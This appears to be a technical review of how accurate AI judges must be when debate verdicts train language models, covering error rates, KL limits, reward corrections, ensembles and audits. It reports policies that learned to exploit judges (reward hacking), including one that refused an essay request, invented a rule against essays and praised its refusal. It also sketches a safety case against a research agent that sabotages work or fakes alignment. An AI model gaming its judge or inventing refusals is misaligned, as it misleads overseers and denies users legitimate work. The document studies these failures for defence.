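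*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a gain from debate with judges that had first been trained on correct answers. The judges read transcripts of three-turn debates and labelled new questions, and a student model learned from those labels. The judges had 7 billion parameters, while the debaters and the student had 14 billion. The table shows the student's accuracy on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning (CosmosQA).

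| Source of the student's labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| One judge with a debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Four judges reading the same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Four judges, each reading a different debate | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| Correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

A single debate added only 0.2 points. Most of the improvement came from averaging the judgments of four different debates about each answer, and extra judges reading the same debate added almost nothing. This agrees with the follow-up to Arcadia's experiment, even though the models, tasks and methods differ. A designer who collects debate verdicts as training labels may do better to run several debates on each answer than to have more judges read the same debate.

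Lang and colleagues also report a gain on human preference data, the task closest to ordinary reward modelling. However, a student trained on the true labels scored only 50.8% on this task, where guessing would score 50%. None of the models had learned to predict the preferences, so the gain is not evidence for or against debate.

Both studies support the idea that a learner can average out scattered errors in debate labels, but neither optimized a policy against the student. The inputs were fixed, so no policy could search for answers that the student overrated. Lang and colleagues' judges had also learned from correct answers to similar questions, and a developer would not have such answers for the questions where debate is most needed.

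*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy on other models' judgments, though without a debate. The policy earned a reward when its answer matched the consensus of a panel of different models. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points when it trained on the correct answers and 1.5 when it trained on its own majority vote. The policy could not increase its reward by presenting its solution more persuasively, because the panel's answer did not depend on the presentation, but it could still learn the panel's wrong answers. A developer could similarly use debate to settle the answer to each training question before the policy attempts it, but only for questions whose answers are short enough to compare.

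## How accurate the judge must be

In the experiments so far, one judge kept improving its policy even as its own accuracy fell, and several judges that were right most of the time made their policies worse. How accurate a judge must be therefore depends on what kind of errors it makes and how much training changes the policy.

### Better than guessing

When errors are random, any J above zero pushes the policy in the right direction, though a low J slows training. You can't tell from accuracy alone whether J is positive. Suppose 70% of the policy's answers are correct. A judge that accepts 60% of the correct answers and 23% of the wrong ones is right about 65% of the time, and its J is 0.37. A judge that accepts 90% of the correct answers and 93% of the wrong ones is also right about 65% of the time, but its J is −0.03, so it would slowly make the policy worse. In this example, J is guaranteed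 to be positive only if the judge's accuracy exceeds 70%, which is the accuracy it would get by accepting every answer.

A judge with a good average J can still do harm on some topics. Suppose J is 0.8 on nine topics out of ten and −0.4 on the tenth, where the judge holds a misconception. The average is 0.68, but training pushes the policy towards wrong answers on the tenth topic.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a case like this. They had 15 language models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, without an answer key. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which equals (1 + J)/2. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 even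 for the most capable judges, so J was about 0.3. On equally hard language-reasoning problems, the judges did worse than guessing, so J was negative. No critic took part, but developers want to use debate for these kinds of question.

### Judges that helped and judges that harmed

Training results suggest that J must be well above zero. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with GRPO and 16 answers per problem, using a different judge in each run. The judges could see the correct answer. The researchers had already tested them on 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response labelled by people. Half the responses were correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

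*Checking the Checkers* reports that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it.

| Judge | Accuracy with the correct answer | J | Accuracy without it | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 55.4% | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 62.1% | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 74.4% | Better |
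| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | – | Better |

The experiment had no judge with an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so the dividing line could be anywhere in that range, and it could be different for another policy or task.

Random errors can't easily explain the table. At a J of 0.62, they should have slowed learning without reversing it, and *Rate or Fate?* recorded gains at a J of only 0.3. Either the weaker judges made errors the policy could exploit, or they were much worse at judging the policy's answers than the test answers. Yan and colleagues blame bias in the rewards, but they say their benchmark can't identify reward hacking. The 81% judge may have failed because of which answers it got wrong, and a judge with the same accuracy but random errors might have succeeded.

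The researchers also built a harder test from 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. Qwen3-4B judged 72.4% of them correctly, but rejecting every answer would have scored almost as well, since 70.9% were wrong. The policy trained with Qwen3-4B as the judge still improved, so a judge can be useful in training even if it adds little on the most disputed answers.

In two other comparisons, better judges led to better models, but neither comparison identifies the minimum accuracy needed. When Yan and colleagues used judges to filter training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, the examples chosen by gpt-oss-20b produced a better model on all three mathematics tests than those chosen by a judge with 73% accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in Plesner and colleagues' work on Python problems, the policy's best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the checker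 and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker. Plesner and colleagues saw much smaller losses when they flipped 20% or 30% of rewards at random.

### Without an answer key

The judges in *VerifyBench* had an easier task than a debate judge. Their instructions were to compare the final answer with the correct one and ignore the reasoning. Many of their mistakes came from failing to recognize a match, for instance when the policy listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. A debate judge has to decide whether the answer is right, and reads a solution that the policy can fill with persuasive material.

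Yan and colleagues tested 12 models with and without the correct answer, and removing it lowered the accuracy of all but the weakest. The best model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 93.8% to 80.2%, so without the answer all 12 were below the 81% threshold. That threshold does not apply directly to judges without an answer key, because Kenton and colleagues' judge had none and still improved its policy, both with and without a critic.

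Elasky and colleagues' debate judges were right in about 78% to 92% of cases, which covers almost all of the untested range. The judge in their larger Qwen pairing had a J of about 0.62 under debate, the same as the 81% judge that harmed its policy. It therefore isn't safe to assume that the debate judge is good enough. But the equal J doesn't show that training on its verdicts would fail, because the two judges make different mistakes and a critic in the debate may expose some of them.

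### Rare errors and KL divergence

A judge's accuracy on the starting policy's answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers the policy will give later. Suppose the judge's only mistake is that it always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, which the policy initially gives once in 1,000 attempts. The judge is 99.9% accurate at the start, and a test on 1,000 of these initial answers has a 37% chance of including no example of the mistake.

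If training raises the share of such answers from p to q without otherwise changing how the policy responds, then

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.001, the distances are short:

| Share of answers that exploit the error | Judge's accuracy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 5.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 6.9 |

Best-of-n can move the policy just as far with much less risk from this error. By the usual formula, best-of-42 also has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats, but a sample of 42 answers includes the bad kind only 4% of the time, so the judge can choose it no more often than that. The developer would have to draw 693 answers, for a KL divergence of about 5.5 nats, before the sample included it half the time. Reinforcement learning can use almost all of its KL divergence to make a single kind of answer more likely.

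High starting accuracy and a limit on KL divergence therefore can't together provide a useful guarantee. Suppose a developer lets the policy move by 5 nats and wants to be sure that no error spreads to more than 5% of its answers. In the worst case, the error would have to appear in fewer than about one in 10⁴⁵ answers at the start, and no test of a judge could show that an error is that rare.

A KL penalty offers more protection because the policy moves only as far as the extra reward justifies. If other answers earn an average reward of 0.9, the bad kind makes up more than half of the output once the penalty weight falls to about 0.014. If they earn only 0.5, this happens at a weight of about 0.07. Containing the same error therefore takes a stronger penalty when the judge is strict with ordinary answers.

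In practice, training may not find an error this rare. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies never learned to exploit a trick that earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per training step at the start. An error that occurs once in 1,000 answers would earn about 0.26 rewards per step with 256 answers per step. It would reach 1.92 with roughly 2,000 answers per step, so a judge that seems safe in a small run might not be safe in a larger one.

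### When the policy outgrows the judge

A judge can become less accurate as the policy improves, even if the policy learns no particular trick for fooling it. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong. If the judge accepted 95% of correct solutions from both models, its J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

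Solutions from weaker models often contained contradictions or other visible mistakes. Stronger models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, producing a well-organized solution with a wrong answer. As the models improved, judges became slightly better at recognizing correct solutions, but this didn't make up for the wrong ones they missed.

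Judges rejected more correct solutions when the problems were hard, because they often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own attempts could go wrong. In a sample of these rejections, 39.1% contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. The share of wrong solutions that judges rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. A developer who makes the training problems harder as the policy improves might therefore see judges reject more correct solutions and accept more wrong ones.

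A more capable judge did not always help. When strong models wrote the solutions, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference. With either judge, filtering out rejected solutions raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o helped weaker models more. On one group of fairly easy problems, it cut the gap between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5.

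Zhou and colleagues compared different models, all older than today's best, and did not follow one policy through training. None of those models had been trained to get higher scores from the judge, so the comparison isolates how a model's greater skill can affect the judge's accuracy. Training also rewards a policy for exploiting the judge's errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. In a test before training, a weak judge had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. During training, the share of its newly awarded credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. The weak judge's errors built up in the answers that were earning the policy more reward, and the earlier test could not have shown them there.

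### Why a low false-positive rate matters most

On hard questions, even a very accurate judge can accept more wrong answers than correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a developer who draws N answers, asks a judge for a verdict on each and picks one of the accepted answers at random. If the judge accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that it accepts any given answer is s = tp + f(1 − p), and

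chance of success = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the product approaches a ceiling of tp/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct (precision).

Suppose the policy answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. The judge is right 98.9% of the time and has a J of 0.89.

| Answers drawn | Chance of success | Chance if the judge made no false positives |
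|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 41% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 99.99% |

Even with unlimited answers, this judge can't get the success rate above 48%. Cutting false positives from 1% to 0.1% of wrong answers would raise that limit to 90%, although the judge's overall accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false positives lower the chance of success by at most the false-positive rate times the number of answers, so a developer who tests the judge with only ten answers would hardly notice them and could mistake an imperfect judge for a perfect one.

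Repeated training can get past this ceiling if the judge's errors are random, because each round of filtering improves the mix of answers that the judge sees next. This may explain some conflicting advice noted in *Checking the Checkers*. Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritizing precision, while *Rate or Fate?* recommends maximizing J. Precision limits how much a single round of selection can achieve, while J determines how fast a policy improves over many rounds when errors are random. If the policy can exploit the false positives, neither precision nor J is enough when measured only at the start.

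When a judge gives scores, the developer can accept only the highest-scoring answers. A ROC curve shows the effect of every possible cut-off by plotting the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted. The strictest cut-offs, which let through few false positives, lie near the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, used this curve to study two ways of choosing among answers: best-of-n and rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above a cut-off. Rejection sampling did better for the same amount of computation. With unlimited computation, both methods reach the same accuracy, and Dorner and colleagues show that the slope of the curve near the origin determines it. In odds, the relationship is

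final odds of a correct answer = starting odds × slope near the origin

If half the policy's answers are correct and the slope is 20, the final accuracy is about 95%. At a slope of 1, strict selection leaves accuracy at 50%, and at 0.5 it lowers accuracy to 33%. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones at its usual cut-off could have any of these slopes. In the earlier example with persuasive wrong answers, J is 0.67 at the start, but the slope is zero because the answers with the highest approval rate are all wrong, so accuracy falls towards zero as the developer draws more answers.

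Accuracy tests usually weight all answers equally, but when a judge selects from many answers, the result depends on the few it rates highest. Dorner and colleagues conclude that results with little computation generally cannot be used to predict results with much more, and their experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems are consistent with this. A debate judge that looks good with best-of-4 may therefore reach a much lower maximum performance than expected as the number of answers grows.

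### Accurate scores that barely differ

Reward models also need to separate answers clearly enough for training to make progress. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. The paper compares accuracy with reward variance, which is how much scores vary among the answers the policy is likely to give.

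A reward model fitted to the verdicts of the harsh judge from the previous section might score correct answers 0.15 and wrong ones 0.05, while one fitted to the original judge's verdicts would score them 0.90 and 0.20. Both models rank every correct answer above every wrong one, so both have perfect accuracy. But the first model's scores are only a seventh as far apart, so their variance is 49 times smaller.

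Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

1 / (average reward variance at the start)^(1/3)

With a variance 49 times smaller, this minimum is about 3.7 times as long, and the actual delay may be longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient can't recover quickly during training. This holds for any reward function, including the proxy, the true reward, and one that counts answers containing a trick, so a reward model with nearly flat scores also delays judge hacking.

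They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to improve the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. This is possible because most pairs may hardly matter. A reward model could score one excellent answer far above all the others and put those others in exactly the wrong order. Its accuracy would be close to zero, yet it would push the policy quickly towards the excellent answer. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible answer. However, experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and sometimes a proxy with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did.

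GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which partly compensates for low reward variance but also amplifies noise. If a judge's average approval is 0.52 for correct answers and 0.48 for wrong ones, eight votes per answer will often rank a wrong answer above a correct one, and the division gives those errors as much influence as the real differences.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A judge might separate a beginner's answers well but give nearly the same score to everything an expert writes. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that rating a reward model properly requires considering the policy it will train. They also warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead if the policy's answers differ from the benchmark's.

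Other training results suggest that a judge's accuracy does not fully predict the quality of the trained policy. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a checker far more accurate than a standard rule-based one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another experiment, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a benchmark than specialized reward models, but training with it produced better policies.

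### How much error a safety case can allow

A developer arguing that a system is safe needs to know what the remaining errors could do. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The case rests on four claims. The first is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible. The second is that an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′. The third is that continued training during deployment keeps the agent's error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε. The fourth is that errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

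The second claim depends most directly on the judge. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. They expect random judging errors to cancel out over training, so the case only needs limits on systematic errors. The first limit is on how far human judgments depart from the truth, which corresponds to the judge's own error. The second is on how far a model that imitates the human judges departs from their judgments, which corresponds to the fitting error of a reward model trained on debate verdicts.

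The sketch does not give a number for either limit, and the researchers say it is hard to know how low is low enough. Trial debates could measure human error on mathematics problems with known answers, but the results might not apply to questions without checkable answers. The researchers expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They also say no one could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

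A poor judge would weaken the first and third claims too. The first requires evidence that the agent has not avoided strategies that would earn it more reward. This is reassuring only if the reward is trustworthy, because an agent that explores thoroughly under a biased judge will find more of the judge's errors. The third relies on retraining with the same reward, which can keep the agent's behavior close to what the judge approves of but can't correct the judge's errors.

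The fourth claim is where the case allows for error. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do much damage before the next round of training. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates and T the total number of decisions. Ignoring constants, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss compared with an aligned system could be at most

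ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the loss from adapting as conditions change, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second is the loss from errors that remain after training, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If k is 10 and ε′ is 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. After 100 million, the second is ten times the first. More training data or time doesn't remove the remaining errors if they come from the judge, so the developer has to keep ρ small.

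In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They also restrict the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, where they expect people to be less biased. The researchers assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that effective sabotage would still take more bad actions than the agent could fit into one run.

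That argument depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose each run contains 500 actions, 1% of all actions are bad, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions in one run. If the errors are independent, a run has five bad actions on average, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. But if the same 1% comes from a trick that makes every action bad in one run out of 100, the chance of sabotage is 1%. A safety requirement therefore has to limit the errors in any single run as well as the average across runs. The researchers note that the calculation also fails if the agent can coordinate across runs.

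The final check on each paper has the same weakness. A version of the model trained as a checker debates whether the paper is sound, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every one of n debates. If a false paper has an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, only about 0.03% of false papers pass five. But if a fifth of false papers contain a flaw that the judge always misses, that fifth will pass however many debates the developers run.

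High-stakes uses would need much more, because a single error could cause great harm. The fourth claim then fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining after a disastrous action comes too late. The developer would need evidence that the system behaves as well in new situations as it did in training, and that it was not merely pretending to be aligned during training. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and debating them before the system takes any. They think this might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth.

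People might make fewer mistakes about the most harmful actions, which would leave mostly minor errors. If so, a judge with a modest overall error rate might still be accurate enough on the most harmful actions. To support this, the developer would have to measure the judge's errors on severe cases separately, since those cases could be too rare to affect its average accuracy.

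## What reduces each kind of error

Most remedies for judging errors work against only some kinds. *Checking the Checkers* found that researchers had tested most remedies against a single kind of error, and had not shown that any of them works against all three kinds (random, systematic and exploitable). The most direct way to reduce random errors is to average the verdicts of several debates about each answer. A developer who can't run several debates per answer can try to correct for random errors during training.

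### Correcting rewards for known error rates

When a judge's errors are random, a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate f on average and a correct answer earns f + J. A developer who knows both numbers can undo the distortion:

corrected reward = (proxy reward − f) / J

For the judge in the earlier table, with f = 0.2 and J = 0.7, an accepted answer now gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Correct answers then get 1 on average and wrong answers get 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

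*Noise-corrected GRPO* builds this into training. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels f, so the correction only divides every advantage by J. This leads to the same end point as multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by J, so it also loosens the restraint on everything else the judge rewards, including its systematic errors. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* instead divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without judging errors.

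They tested the Dr. GRPO version on GSM8K. With error-free rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

| Policy | Source of the reward | J | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Answer key with random flips | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Answer key with random flips | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Answer key with random flips | 0.7 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
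| Qwen3-0.6B | Reward model (AceMath-7B) | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Reward model (AceMath-7B) | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

At J = 0.7, Llama trained with the correction did better than Llama trained on error-free rewards, so the method must have done more than undo the errors. The researchers suggest that it also acts as regularization. Larger updates may have helped too.

Chance may explain some of the smaller gains. In standard GRPO, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should leave every advantage unchanged. Yet one run with this incomplete correction scored 72.8%, 3.7 points below the uncorrected run's 76.5%. That difference is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the full correction, which scored 79.1%.

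To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the training problems and created wrong answers by changing numbers in half of the correct ones. With 747 answers of each kind, by their bound, the estimate of J is within about 0.11 of the true value at 95% confidence. But a judge that detects altered numbers may still miss the policy's own mistakes, which are often more plausible.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed a similar correction and another that needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough. When the checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the method raised the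 score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Rechecking rejections suits rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but it would not catch wrong answers that a debate judge accepts.

These corrections assume that the same error rates apply to every question and answer. That assumption did not hold in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where the second correction failed. When half of the mathematics answer keys were wrong, that correction and four other modified algorithms all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. On the database queries, models trained with the correction remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind, and one did worse than it had without the correction.

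The correction would do harm in the earlier example of a judge with a misconception about one topic in ten. Dividing every advantage by the average J of 0.68 makes the push towards wrong answers on that topic about 1.5 times as strong. Estimating J separately for each topic would fix this, because dividing by that topic's J of −0.4 reverses the push, but the developer would need trusted answers on every topic. Per-topic estimates still would not help against a trick that works within a topic, because the correction gives the same reward to every accepted answer.

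### Combining reward models

A reward model adds its own fitting errors to the judge's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tried to reduce the fitting errors by training five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. The setup followed Gao and colleagues' experiment, with a trusted scorer of 7 billion parameters and reward models of up to 1.3 billion. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

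They combined the five scores by averaging them, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, using an ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its reward models prevented overoptimization, even with flipped labels. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when labels were flipped. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

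The cautious methods work when the reward models make different mistakes. Here are some invented scores:

| Answer | Judge's approval rate | Scores from five reward models | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Strange, unlike the training data | 10% | 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.70, 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 98% | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 |

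Taking the lowest of the five reward models' scores stops the policy from exploiting the strange answer, because only some of the models overrated it. The persuasive answer still ranks first, because all five models correctly learned that the judge likes it.

Later work suggests that changing only the random seed gives limited variety in judges' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two judges trained with different seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula that Kohli used for panels, five judges with a correlation of 0.375 are worth only two independent judges. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

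*Checking the Checkers* reports that the most common remedy in the recent literature on faulty checkers is a better checker. Other researchers restrain the policy's updates instead of combining reward models. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, one such method, gradient regularization, did not stop accepted wrong answers from becoming more common.

### Fresh verdicts on current answers

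Collecting new verdicts on the policy's current answers also reduces fitting errors. If the policy has found strange answers that the reward model scores too highly, the judge can reject them and the developer can retrain the reward model. A critic in the new debates may also expose a flaw that the reward model fails to penalize.

But fresh verdicts also contain the judge's own errors, and they contain many more than the original set did if the policy has learned to exploit those errors. The table shows this for the earlier example with three types of answer, comparing 1,000 verdicts collected before training with 1,000 collected after strong optimization (b = 0.02).

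| | Before training | After strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 450 of 500 | 279 of 310 |
| Plainly wrong answers accepted | 96 of 480 | – |
| Persuasive wrong answers accepted | 20 of 20 | 676 of 690 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 20% | 71% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 83% | 29% |

Retraining on the new data, which has 690 persuasive answers instead of 20, mainly gives the reward model a more precise estimate of the judge's bias.

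Moya and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can't show whether any accepted answers are wrong. As in Li and Cai's pair of situations, the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Therefore, no adjustment based only on that record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted wrong answers without also reducing correct ones.

The proof assumes that the developer has no other information about correctness, which is rarely true. For example, a developer can tell without an answer key that the words "Thought Process:" don't solve a mathematics problem. Subtle errors are harder to catch because recognizing them may require knowledge that the developer was relying on the debate to provide.

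### Separating quality from shared biases

Averaging judges' scores does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove it in *CARE* by modelling why the judges agree. *CARE* treats each score as the result of the answer's true quality and other hidden influences, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once.

If two of three judges give a bonus for length, averaging all three scores keeps two thirds of the bonus. But those two judges' scores also rise and fall together in a way that the third judge's don't, which is evidence that something besides quality influences them.

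CARE searches for such patterns in the correlations among many judges' scores. It first separates direct links between particular judges from influences that many of them share. It then splits the shared part into separate factors, selects one to represent quality, and uses it to combine the scores. On 12 public benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods of combining scores.

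The method can't identify from the scores alone which factor is quality. By default, one version assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. That would be risky for the model judges in *Judging the Judges*, most of which strongly preferred markdown to identical text without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of answers rated by people.

Training could also make the default assumption less reliable. At first, answers differ greatly in quality, so quality may well explain most of the agreement among judges. Once most answers are good, the remaining differences may be mainly in style, and CARE could mistake a style preference for a judgment of quality. *Checking the Checkers* found no test of CARE in reinforcement learning. In the tests it describes, CARE beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two phrases known to fool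 judges.

### Judges that reason before deciding

A developer can also use a judge that reasons for longer before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests without an answer key, such as writing tasks. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the trusted judge and used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these scored immediately, while others reasoned first. They then used each small judge to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

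Every judge that scored immediately led to judge hacking. Larger ones only delayed it and allowed a higher peak, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. The judges that had learned to imitate the trusted judge's reasoning seemed to solve the problem, because the trusted judge's ratings of the policies trained with them kept rising.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with trusted judge (maximum 100) | Trusted judge's ratings revealed hacking |
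|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, immediate score, with criteria written by the trusted judge | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the trusted judge | 89.3 | No |

Agreement before training was a poor guide, since the judge with the highest agreement still led to hacking. More reasoning helped. Judges trained to reason for about 43 tokens (words or parts of words) led to worse hacking than those that used about 200, and judges that used about 980 produced the policies that the trusted judge rated highest.

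When the researchers read the answers of one highly rated policy, they found that it had learned to fool the trusted judge too. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, invented a rule against writing essays, inserted a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and then praised its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected. The trick still worked after they rewrote the trusted judge's instructions to warn against it.

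The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. The small judge may have learned some of the trusted judge's weaknesses by copying its reasoning, so a policy that fooled one could fool the other. A developer who evaluates a trained policy only with a stronger model may therefore mistake a trick that also fools that model for real improvement. A critic might have pointed out that the rule was invented, but this experiment didn't include one.

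Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that retrained a judge on words and symbols that had fooled it. Over ten repetitions of policy training, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

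### Audits against trusted answers

An audit compares a sample of the judge's verdicts with answers that the developer has good reason to trust. These answers provide information about correctness that fresh verdicts lack, so an audit can reveal systematic errors as well as random ones. The developer can also use the results in training, as in the earlier trials with a trusted checker.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

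The researchers then audited some of the accepted answers during training. Their method calculates which change to the policy would make the audited wrong answers less likely. It removes any part that would affect the overall acceptance rate and adds the rest to the normal update, so probability moves from accepted wrong answers to correct ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

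The theoretical guarantee requires the audits to cover every kind of accepted error the policy produces, although partial coverage can be enough in practice if the errors are similar. In this experiment, the researchers had deliberately taught the model one obvious trick beforehand, so even a small sample would have contained many examples of it. A developer looking for several rare tricks would need a much better sample.

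Random samples are poor at ruling out rare errors. If an audit of 100 answers finds no mistakes, we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a mistake. Both results apply only to the policy that wrote the answers.

Auditing the answers that strong optimization would select is more efficient than auditing accepted answers at random. In the three-answer example, persuasive wrong answers make up about 3.5% of what the judge accepts at the start, so a random sample of 20 accepted answers would include fewer than one on average. If, for each of 20 questions, the developer draws 100 answers and audits the one with the highest approval rate, about 17 of the 20 audited answers will be persuasive and wrong. This audit would reveal the problem before any training.

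In a related experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, a model rewarded itself for agreeing with its own majority vote, which normally led to collapse. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

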